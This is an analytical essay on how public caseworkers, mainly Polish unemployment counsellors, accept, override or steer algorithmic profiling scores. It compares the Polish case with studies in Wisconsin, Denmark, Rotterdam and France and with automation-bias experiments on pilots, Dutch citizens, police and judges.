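According to AlgorithmWatch's summary of the first result, 44% of offices found profiling useless in their daily work. This slightly overstates the survey answer, because a tool that does not improve the choice of help might still be useful for something else, such as structuring an interview. The ministry also counted offices rather than people, so a director may have answered for counsellors who disagreed with the director or with each other.

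Counsellors complained most often about the list of help allowed for each profile, which helps explain why they criticised the system but rarely overruled the score. A counsellor might agree that a man with poor health and little schooling was far from the labour market, as profile III implied, and still think it absurd that the law denied him training. She had no error to report, so to move him to profile II she would have had to invent a justification, which the software would have stored under her name.

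Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) studied why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They combined interviews with statistics and documents, including both editions of the handbook, two letters from the minister to office directors, and four ministry evaluations. They concluded that the reluctance depended on the context counsellors worked in. The policy was ambiguous, the software kept counsellors under surveillance, and office managers passed on their own version of the ministry's policy to them. Working conditions also mattered, and counsellors differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision.

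They also found that counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. If a counsellor entered answers that produced the profile she wanted, she appears in the statistics as having agreed with the algorithm.

The study provides good evidence that counsellors had their own reasons for accepting results they doubted, but weaker evidence about how much each reason mattered. People can misjudge their own motives in an interview, and it is easier to admit to being short of time than to not wanting another client.

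### Policy, organisation, professionalism and technology

Earlier research on why people rely too much on automated systems had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that this left out the circumstances in which caseworkers check a system's results. It draws on research about street-level bureaucracy and how people interact with computers, and uses the Polish case to show that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape this checking.

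The ministry wanted offices all over the country to sort people in the same way, but it also wanted counsellors to have the final say. Frequent overrides would make the offices inconsistent again, but if counsellors never overrode the score, their final say would be a formality. The ministry did not tell them how often they should override it. According to Niklas's article for HIIG, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

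Organisation covers caseloads, shared rooms, bonuses and managers' attitudes. Counsellors will make few changes to the profile if their director wants reasons for each one. Another director might treat the profile as a starting point and expect counsellors to use their own judgement.

Professionalism here means how counsellors understand their job. Some only read the questions aloud. One experienced counsellor said she explained the questions in her own words every day, because people did not understand what they were for. She is more likely to notice when a result makes no sense, since she has had something like a conversation with the person. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became routine over time, and a counsellor who sees it as one more form to complete has little reason to dispute the result.

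Technology includes the warning, the compulsory justification and the hidden points. A designer could, for example, have had the counsellor choose a profile herself before seeing the software's, or write a short justification for every profile, including the ones she accepted. Accepting would then not have been the only quick option, although the interviews would have taken longer.

These groups of reasons overlap. A conscientious counsellor with 15 seconds for each question may behave much like an indifferent one, so understaffing may be mistaken for a lack of professionalism. A counsellor's fear of her supervisors is an organisational reason, but the software kept the record they could use against her.

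Comparing offices helps a little to separate the causes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in many offices in effect left the decision to the computer, while others used its result as one part of a broader diagnosis. In some cases they adjusted the decision to what the jobseeker expected. The offices worked under the same law and used the same software, so neither the law nor the green warning can explain the differences on its own. Managers, caseloads, local job markets and the counsellors themselves are more likely explanations.

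The law and the software may, however, have been decisive in keeping the national override rate low, because every office had them. Testing this would require changing them in some offices and not in others, for example by dropping the compulsory justification in half of the offices and comparing the override rates. Interviews and national statistics cannot replace such a trial, and they cannot rule out that some counsellors trusted the software too much.

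### A comparison with France

A French study offers a useful comparison, though it addresses a slightly different question from whether counsellors in other countries override the score as rarely. *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool* (Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi, 2024) uses interviews and written sources to examine how statistical profiling became acceptable inside the French employment service. Such profiling had a winding history in France.

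Delpierre and colleagues studied the stage before the tool reached frontline advisers, when other people in the organisation worked to make it seem legitimate. We therefore cannot tell from their study whether French advisers reject the tool's results more often than Polish counsellors did. In Poland, the ministry similarly promoted profiling as objective. A counsellor who overrode a result was therefore disagreeing with a recommendation about one jobseeker and also putting her own judgment above a method that the ministry had presented as better.

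Yet judging by the 2016 survey, the Polish ministry did not persuade the offices. At most about a third of them thought that profiling helped them direct assistance better, but their counsellors still accepted nearly all of its results. Staff support may make compliance easier, but the ministry got compliance without much of it.

The Polish override rate may well have been unusually low, since probably few other agencies combined a secret formula with four-minute interviews and an on-screen warning. A fair comparison of override rates would have to account for how long interviews last, whether staff must justify an override, and whether they can get the same result by changing an answer.

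## How do workers shape the score through what they enter?

Polish counsellors could get a different profile by changing an answer, and the ministry did not count this as an override. Counsellors entered 16 of the 24 answers themselves. They chose how to word each question, whether to ask it, and which box came closest to the reply. An override rate below 1% is therefore compatible with counsellors using a good deal of discretion before the score appeared.

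Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska asked staff and jobseekers what happened in these interviews. Their study is good evidence of how counsellors dealt with awkward replies, but it can't show how often a counsellor's choice of box moved a jobseeker into another profile.

### Steering, skipping and judging

Counsellors had the most trouble with the question of what the jobseeker was ready to do to improve his chances of finding work. The experienced counsellor who put the questions in her own words said that staff had to "steer" the conversation at this point. The jobseeker could not see the list of answers, so the way she explained the question mattered. If she asks whether he would work shifts or part time, she has told him two of the options, while a colleague who only reads the question aloud may hear just "I don't know" from the same man.

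Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. A counsellor might see from the file that a man had turned down several jobs and conclude that he didn't want to work. But he may have had good reasons at the time, and his situation may have changed since. With this shortcut, the score could also count the same refusals twice, because the software already took them from the office's records.

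Other replies came with a condition. A jobseeker might be willing to commute three hours a day, or to move abroad, if the pay was high enough. The list had boxes for long commutes and for going abroad, but no way to record a condition. The counsellor had to decide on the spot whether a conditional offer counted as readiness. If he offered nothing else and she decided it did not count, she might have to tick "I'm not ready to do anything", the only answer to this question that the designers treated as a bad sign. The jobseeker could not correct her because he did not see what she ticked.

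### Three ways to record homelessness

Another question was about what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although jobseekers kept mentioning both. Counsellors described three strategies for a homeless jobseeker.

Some counsellors ticked the option that seemed closest. One chose "too much competition" if she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health or a lack of conviction that the person needed to work. The third strategy was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

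The choice of strategy could change how the man looked on file. "Too much competition" attributes his difficulty to the labour market, "lack of conviction that I need to work" attributes it to his character, and neither records that he has nowhere to live. Workers in the same office used both the first and third strategies, so two homeless people could say the same things there and be treated differently.

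### One reply, two profiles

The man of 52 in the earlier example had 61 points, which put him in profile III because the cut-off was 59. Suppose he tells the counsellor that he needs the health insurance and would also like the office to find him a job. Both are true, but she has to tick one main reason for registering. If she ticks insurance, he keeps his 61 points and stays in profile III. If she ticks help in finding a job, his score drops to 57 and he goes into profile II. The ministry's statistics would show no override in either case.

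A counsellor who wanted to get him into profile II but had never seen the points would have had to guess which answer to interpret generously. For each of four questions, the table shows the most that a more favourable answer could have improved his score, with everything else unchanged.

| Question | Most points saved | New total | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-wage job or no job | 1 | 60 | III |
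| Reason to work apart from the income | 2 | 59 | II |
| Main reason for registering | 4 | 57 | II |
| When available to start | 8 | 53 | II |

Of the four answers, the one about willingness to take a minimum-wage job is the only one she could have changed and still left him in profile III, even though it sounds the most important. He was also unusually easy to help because his score was so close to the cut-off. With 70 points, he would have stayed in profile III whichever of these answers she changed, and she would not have known that either.

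Counsellors had some basis for their guesses, because the handbook contained hints about which motives the ministry approved of. But they had little reason to think that, for a homeless jobseeker, "too much competition" would score better or worse than "health restrictions".

Two counsellors who felt equally sorry for two similar men could therefore put one in profile II and the other in profile III. An auditor who checked the files would find that the software had added up the points correctly for both men, and would need a recording of the interviews to see that the counsellors had treated similar replies differently.

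Secrecy had one advantage here. A counsellor who doesn't know how points are assigned can't reliably do a favour for a friend, but she also can't reliably help someone who deserves it.

The ministry had introduced profiling partly to get rid of this kind of personal judgment. Under the earlier system, staff checked whether a person belonged to a group named in the law, such as people unemployed for a certain time. If they got it wrong, a superior could point to the rule they had misapplied. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that profiling moved discretion into an area with virtually no legal rules. For example, there was no statutory rule for which box a counsellor should tick for a man who would commute if the pay was good.

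### What publication changed

After the 2016 court ruling, the Panoptykon foundation published the scoring rules, so counsellors could look up how each answer affected the score instead of guessing. A counsellor could see that "unable to tell" added 8 points to a jobseeker's score and work out whether another answer would bring it below the cut-off. Publication therefore helped counsellors steer the score more accurately without making the steering any more visible.

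AlgorithmWatch reports that some jobseekers used the information to game the system. It is harder to say what counsellors did, because nobody seems to have compared the answers they entered before and after publication. The share of people in profile III stayed at roughly a third from 2015 to 2019, so there is no sign of a large shift in either direction. This is weak evidence, though, because some counsellors may have steered people up while others steered them down.

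Publishing the points table was less useful to an honest jobseeker who wanted to check his own result, because he also needed the 16 answers that the counsellor had entered. Two years after the ruling, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska wrote that the unemployed still did not know which answers counsellors had ticked.

### When workers know which way the answers push

Child-welfare workers in Wisconsin have a much better idea of what their answers do. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at an agency that works for the state, including 80 observed team meetings and interviews with 20 staff. Caseworkers there fill in CANS, a 104-item questionnaire about a foster child's needs and strengths. Its designers meant it to help professionals share information about a child, but an algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental health services,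 choose one of five levels of foster care and set the foster parents' pay.

Four in five interviewees said they had to use the level of care that CANS recommended. If workers can't reject the result, the obvious way to exercise judgment is through the answers they enter, and staff gave several reasons for changing them. One child had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after the child. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so the staff "edit scores in anticipation". Other workers feared losing a good foster home because the basic pay was low, so they exaggerated the child's needs. When CANS recommended a residential centre that had no free places, staff changed the scores to fit a less well-equipped group home or foster family.

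New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the payment without attracting attention. Polish counsellors probably could not have taught each other such a method while the points were secret.

Knowing which way an answer would move the score did not give the Wisconsin workers full control, because the same answers determine three things. A worker who exaggerates a child's needs to get the family more money may also send the child to therapy. Saxena and Guha report that children were sent to services they did not need. Only two of their interviewees were case managers, and most of the others were supervisors or consultants, so much of the evidence about what caseworkers enter is second-hand. The evidence from the meetings partly makes up for this.

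In Australia, the inputs can be changed more openly. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) discusses a questionnaire that estimates a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. It relies on people to disclose problems such as mental illness, criminal convictions or violence at home. Many don't disclose them at the first assessment, so they get less support than they are entitled to. Once they tell an adviser in person, they can be reclassified and get more help. The article is conceptual and relies on earlier research for this point. Its main concern is the online service that Australia planned for most jobseekers from mid-2022, which has no such meetings. A jobseeker who hid his depression at the first assessment could then remain in the wrong category.

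### What workers keep out of the file

Workers can also shape a record by leaving things out. For *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers at a Danish job centre for a total of four weeks between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. The caseworkers had no automated score and had to put each person in one of two legal categories, "ready to work" or "ready for activation measures". The second required documents such as medical records. One caseworker said that "you have to be almost dead" to get into the second category.

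The caseworkers therefore used their own labels. They divided people in both categories into "light" and "heavy". A "heavy" person in the first category was formally ready to work but had little prospect of a job. "Coming" people were waiting for the paperwork that would move them to the second category. These labels affected how caseworkers treated people. One caseworker ran a course on job skills and invited only "the best" people from the second category. Another had a "heavy" client who struggled even to get up in the morning. The law required her to apply for two jobs a week, but the caseworker let her apply for two a fortnight, fearing that a sanction would be more than she could cope with.

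None of the caseworkers would put these labels in the file. Clients had the right to read it and would not want to see themselves described as "heavy". The caseworkers also worried that a label would stick after the person had changed. One had taken over the case of a man whom a colleague described as aggressive and found him not at all aggressive. All of them knew that the research was meant to inform AI tools for their office, which may have made them more inclined to stress the dangers of writing things down.

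When managers watch the records more closely, workers may enter data just to avoid questions. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis, includes a study of a dashboard at Rotterdam's employment department, based on 34 interviews and seven observations in autumn 2021. The dashboard gives each work coach an overview of their clients and shows managers which information is missing, but it doesn't score anyone. Coaches who cared most about personal contact often put off the data entry, recorded the bare minimum or recorded nothing. Some kept unofficial lists. One coach, whose job included teaching colleagues to use the dashboard, admitted to "filling just for the sake of filling" so that the manager would not ask questions.

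Clients can miss job opportunities when coaches leave fields blank. If an employer wants someone with a driving licence, a coach can filter the dashboard for clients who have one, but the results will omit any driver whose coach never entered the licence. Chasing up blank fields doesn't ensure that the entries are true, however. A manager can see that a coach has recorded a conversation about training, but not whether the client got to explain what he wanted to learn.

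### Care or arbitrary treatment?

These practices can be seen as care for the individual case. Saxena and Guha call the editing of CANS scores "repair work", meaning the extra labour needed to keep a faulty system usable. No form can anticipate everything that matters. Considine and colleagues give the example of rules that excuse a jobseeker from his obligations during a "personal crisis". The death of a pet might not seem to qualify, but it might if the jobseeker lived alone and his dog had kept him company for ten years. Someone who has talked to him should decide whether it does. On this view, the Danish caseworker who was lenient about her client's job applications was doing her job well.

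The objection to workers adjusting scores is that a person's treatment then depends on which worker handles the case, and sometimes on who pushes hardest. A supervisor in Wisconsin described foster parents who had been paid $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next. Families who did everything right could see their pay fall, because a child who got better scored lower. Another supervisor said that some excellent foster parents got half as much as others who made no effort. If caseworkers raise scores for families who complain, those who don't complain lose out further.

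The Danish caseworkers' reason for keeping labels out of the file is considerate, but it leaves people unable to challenge those labels. The right to read one's file is useful partly because it lets a person dispute what it says. If someone misses a course because a caseworker doesn't count him among "the best", he can't object to that judgment because he never sees it.

Both readings are plausible, even if the workers meant well. The same informal labels helped one woman in Denmark avoid a sanction and kept other people off a course. The course may have been right for the people invited, but an outsider can't check that without a record of the reasons. The Polish design looks especially poor in this respect, because the ministry required a written justification for an override but not for ticking a different box. This made the reviewable form of discretion harder to use than the hidden one.

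### What a model would learn from these records

Agencies may later use the recorded answers to train a statistical model, which then reflects the workers' compromises as well as the facts. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers have "too much competition" on file. The answer is true for 900 of them, and 40% of these (360 people) are still unemployed a year later. The other 100 are homeless, and 90% of them (90 people) are still unemployed. A model using only this answer would predict the group's overall rate, 45%, for everyone in it. That is five percentage points too high for the 900 and half the true rate for the homeless jobseekers.

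Missing information caused a different problem for developers at the Danish job centre. To predict long-term unemployment, they needed to know, among other things, whether a case had ended with a job. But the most common recorded reasons for closing a person's period in a category were "other" and "change to other match group". Petersen and colleagues accept that a model might use other data, such as the number of years without work, to infer some of what caseworkers leave out. But they doubt that this would capture what caseworkers mean by "heavy", since caseworkers revise that judgment as they get to know a person. Getting staff to record such labels would not solve this, because the model might keep using a label after the caseworker had dropped it.

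How much harm bad entries do to a model depends partly on whether they lean in one direction. Polish counsellors who guessed at the points probably made errors in both directions, and scattered errors tend to make the link between an answer and later unemployment look weaker than it is. The Wisconsin workers knew what result they wanted, so their changes are more likely to lean in one direction. When they alter a child's scores because the residential centres are full, the records understate the need for residential care. An agency that used those records to plan its places could conclude that it had enough.

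## Is following the score a case of automation bias?

In the early period of profiling, Polish counsellors accepted more than 99% of the profiles that the software recommended. They may have done so because of automation bias, or undue reliance on the software, but they may also have trusted a good tool, done what their managers wanted or preferred to stay out of trouble. Researchers can't separate these reasons using the ministry's statistics, but they can partly do so in experiments, where they control when the software is wrong and what else the person can see.

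### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on automation bias was about cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

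Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press the right button when their aircraft reached certain points on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

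The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction that other information contradicts is an error of commission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3% of them. The students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

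A counsellor would make an error of omission if she overlooked a man's homelessness because the questionnaire had no box for it. She would make an error of commission if she left him in profile III, supposedly for people with little interest in work, after he showed her three job applications from that week.

The 1999 article stresses that the unaided students did better at monitoring. The averages in Skitka's NASA report complicate this finding. The table shows how many events each group got right; the middle row was calculated by subtraction.

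| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 for which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 for which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about six fewer correct responses on events where it failed and about eleven more on events where it worked. A student who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, four more than the average student without it. Using the aid as an alarm and then checking the gauge would have been better still, but the joystick task left little attention for that. Whether the overall gain is worth having depends on how serious the errors are, since an airline would not accept a few engines shut down by mistake in return for more punctual radio calls.

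On average, the students underestimated the computer's accuracy. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. In Aviation Today's report on the experiment, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka suggested several causes other than exaggerated faith in the computer. People like to save mental effort, they try less hard when they share a task, and they tend to obey authority, which a computer can seem to have.

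Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Their answers did not match what they had just done, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask officials how they would treat a score.

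### Three experiments on dismissing a teacher

For a long time, hardly anyone tested whether public decision-makers have the same bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) did so in three Dutch survey experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They based their scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good reputation.

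Participants acted as board members of a fictional secondary school. Ordinary citizens can sit on such boards in the Netherlands, so the first two experiments used members of the public. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and the school could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a predicted future performance score from 1 to 10. One group was told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other was told that consultants had. Both groups read that the predictions were 95% accurate.

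The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions she had the best one. Participants therefore had to go against either the score or the personnel officer.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared the algorithm with human consultants because earlier experiments had mostly compared people who got algorithmic advice with people who got none. If people who get algorithmic advice change their decisions, it may be because they listen to expert advice whatever its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc would therefore call it automation bias only if people followed the algorithm more than the consultants.

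The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The last two columns, which concern her name, include only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
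| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it less often. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two samples of citizens, the rates were 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for the consultants. They could still have missed a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.77 to 1.48, where 1 means no difference.

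Most participants sided with the personnel officer, so they did not give in to a number just because a computer had produced it. The teachers were fictional, so there is no later performance to show whether these decisions were right. Anyone who took the 95% accuracy at face value had a good reason to dismiss the teacher with the 4, but about nine in ten participants kept her, so perhaps they relied on the score too little.

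The experiment also made the score easy to resist. The contradicting evidence was a few plain words next to the score, and participants had nothing else to do at the same time. They also had no experience with the tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that pilots and doctors use reliable automation every day, and that officials might defer more once they have worked with a good system for a while.

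### Following the score when it fits a stereotype

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it fits existing beliefs. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The other half saw a typical Dutch surname. Participants dismissed the teacher in 12.3% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one.

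This result is notable but not very firm. The percentages correspond to about 47 people out of 383 and 35 out of 409. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided). Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the Moroccan name raised dismissals from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with 10.6% to 11.6% among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that an algorithm makes people fairer. But the experiment offers little evidence of selective adherence to algorithmic scores in particular.

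The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal, in which wrongful fraud accusations fell heavily on families of foreign descent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. In support of the second point, the 498 civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates (6.9% and 8.8%).

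Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider that the civil servants may have given the answer they thought looked best, since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. Someone who sees the name El Amrani next to an algorithm's low score, a month after such a scandal, can guess what the study is about. Civil servants may also be less prejudiced than the public in this kind of decision, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other research has found discrimination among trained officials. A single survey taken at that moment isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

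American courts provide some evidence of selective adherence outside the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, lay participants were more influenced by the algorithm when it rated a black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and artificial intelligence, cites Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing, in which race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Judges may have had relevant information about defendants that the researchers lacked, so a link with race does not prove prejudice in each case. But it does show that a fairly low rate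 of compliance does not guarantee the independent judgment that reformers have in mind.

### Police officers, child-protection workers and judges

Professional knowledge can have a similar effect to a stereotype. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock system that predicted offenders' escape routes. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and each time chose one of two places to block. They trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, but recommendations that went against it did not change their minds, even when the system explained them.

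Selten and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. However, an officer who ignored the system and followed his own hunch would also appear to follow every recommendation that matched the hunch. An officer who knows an area well also has some reason to doubt a system that sends him to a street he thinks is wrong. The experiment shows convincingly that the officers did not defer to the computer, but it is less clear that they were biased in ignoring it.

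The best recent evidence from real casework also suggests that workers do not defer automatically to scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, that gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm's predictions while they decided where to send investigators. The workers used the predictions to shift investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but they also used some of their own judgment rather than following the predictions mechanically. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%.

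In another trial, judges who received a pretrial risk assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine*. The review also cites 2025 studies in which people frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations. The 70% figure alone does not show how much the judges deferred to the tool, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. If they would have made the recommended decision in 65% of cases anyway, the tool brought at most a small share of decisions into line with its recommendations. If they would have done so in 40% of cases, it had a large influence, which could still have been for the better.

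Newer tools such as chatbots pose a slightly different problem. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A caseworker who could reliably spot inaccurate answers would have little need for a chatbot, so agencies have to know how often it is wrong before they can tell whether it helps overall.

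Trained professionals sometimes rely too much on a computer. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms (cited in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). This is clearer evidence of over-reliance than the experiments with officials have produced. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies because research on over-reliance in workplaces that use modern AI was still limited.

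Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A shadow on a mammogram is ambiguous, so a radiologist who is unsure may rely on the computer's result, whereas a written comment that a teacher is doing well is clear without interpretation.

Time and attention matter as well. Skitka's students had to keep a joystick moving while they watched the gauges, while participants in the teacher survey could compare three short rows at leisure. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency, a closely related failure to monitor a machine, occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. However, Jovchevski and colleagues note that later medical research has found automation bias even in people with only one task.

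High stakes give people a reason to check an automated warning, but they can also make it sensible to act on a doubtful one. A pilot who ignores a real engine fire may lose the aircraft, while shutting down a healthy engine is usually less dangerous. A child-protection worker faces a harder choice, because an unnecessary investigation and a missed case of abuse can both do serious damage.

A Polish counsellor worked in conditions closer to the simulator than to the survey. She had about 15 seconds per question and got a definite category rather than evidence to weigh. Nobody told her later whether the profile had been right. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of Parasuraman and Manzey, specific recommendations and a lack of feedback both make automation bias more likely. But unlike the students, who had gauges they knew to be accurate, she could check the profile only against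 her own impression of the jobseeker.

### Four reasons to accept the same score

Suppose a counsellor accepts profile III for a man who seems keen to work. She may do so because of a cognitive bias, because she reasonably trusts the tool, because her managers want her to, or to protect herself.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the computer without looking at easily available evidence that contradicts it. For example, a counsellor might never open the man's file. In the strong form, she has seen the evidence but follows the computer anyway because she gives it too much authority. She might read about his job applications in the file and still decide that the software must be right. A researcher could detect the weak form from a log of the pages she opened. To detect the strong form, the researcher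 would need to confirm that she had understood the evidence and then ask for her honest opinion of the profile.

Asking her weeks later would be less reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. A counsellor may just as sincerely remember that the man seemed uninterested, even if he had not.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error caused by an unreasonable workload is not automation bias. On this view, many wrong profiles in Poland would not count, because the counsellors had no real chance to check them. The line is hard to draw, though, since a heavy workload is also one reason people substitute the computer's answer for their own search. Whether or not these errors count as automation bias, an agency trying to prevent them would need to give counsellors more time.

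Reasonable trust can look exactly like bias in a single case. Suppose a tool is right about 90% of jobseekers and a counsellor about 80%, that they have only two categories to choose from, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in two situations:

tool right, counsellor wrong = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

tool wrong, counsellor right = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The tool is right in 69% of disagreements (0.18/0.26). If the worker can't tell which disagreements are the exceptions, she does best to accept the score every time, although she will be wrong in 31% of them. An observer who looked only at those errors would see her ignoring her own correct judgment. If the tool were right only 70% of the time overall, it would be right in 37% of disagreements, and she would do better to trust her own judgment.

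An agency could test whether workers follow the score out of reasonable trust or automation bias by varying the tool's reliability and telling them its error rate. Workers with reasonable trust would override a less reliable tool more often, especially for the kinds of client it gets wrong, while biased workers would change their behaviour too little. The Polish ministry could not have run this test because it had no error rate to give workers.

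Skitka's students are easier to judge in this respect. They knew that the gauges were always right, so trust in the aid could justify not checking a gauge, but it could not justify following the aid over a gauge they had read. A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, supports the view that part of the problem was cognitive. Students who had learned about errors of omission and commission beforehand followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given the usual training. But they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, and having a partner did not reduce either type of error.

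The other two explanations do not require the counsellor to believe the score. One is compliance, where she accepts it because her managers or the guidelines expect her to. The other is self-protection, where she accepts it because she could be blamed if she overrode it and things went wrong. In both cases her official decision differs from her private opinion.

Researchers could test for that difference by asking counsellors to write down a profile before seeing the software's, then give a second opinion in confidence before recording the official decision. If seeing the score changes a counsellor's private opinion, the cause is trust or bias. If she still privately thinks the man belongs in profile II but officially accepts profile III, she is complying or protecting herself. Supervisors would have to be kept from seeing the private opinions, because a frightened counsellor won't admit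 her doubts if her supervisor can read them.

Compliance and self-protection are harder to separate from each other. An agency could have managers in some offices tell staff that they expect more independent judgment. In other offices, it could review accepted scores as strictly as overridden ones, so that accepting a score would no longer be safer than overriding it. More overrides in the first group would point to compliance, and more in the second to self-protection. The result might be ambiguous, because a manager's encouragement may also reassure staff who fear blame.

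The direction of overrides, which an overall override rate does not show, is another clue to why workers follow a score. A child-protection worker who fears blame will be reluctant to lower a high risk score, because if the child is then hurt, the record will show that she dismissed the warning. She has less to lose by raising a low score. A worker who follows the tool only because she was told to should rarely change scores in either direction.

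In Poland, the offices had a low opinion of profiling and their staff feared repercussions. This suggests, though only indirectly, that staff followed the scores more to comply and protect themselves than because of automation bias.

A survey experiment like the one about teachers can't establish whether following the score is automation bias, because it removes the circumstances in which workers comply or protect themselves. The participants didn't need a manager's approval. Rejecting the score took the same effort as following it, and nobody asked them to justify their choice. If they were wrong, no real teacher lost her job and no inspector questioned them. About nine in ten rejected the score, which is evidence of how people weigh two pieces of evidence when they are free to choose, but Polish counsellors were much less free.

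Researchers can add a supervisor to the scenario or tell participants that they will have to explain themselves, but this may not reproduce the pressure of a job. Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance in the simulator, but this had no significant effect on their errors. The pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. A counsellor who feels accountable in that way may check every profile and still accept one she knows is wrong if she thinks her supervisor will hold an override against her.

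## Do decisions improve when workers depart from the score?

An agency could make it easier for a counsellor to reject a profile she thinks is wrong. Whether decisions would improve depends on how often she is right when she does so.

Suppose a score answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone needs a training course, and every case has a right answer. Let e be the share of cases in which the score is wrong, r the share in which workers override it, and p the share of overrides that are right. A right override removes an error and a wrong one adds an error, so

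remaining error = e − rp + r(1 − p) = e − r(2p − 1)

Suppose a score is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases and workers override it in six, which is about the early Polish rate. Even if all six overrides are right, 144 errors remain. If only three are right, the other three introduce new errors and the total stays at 150.

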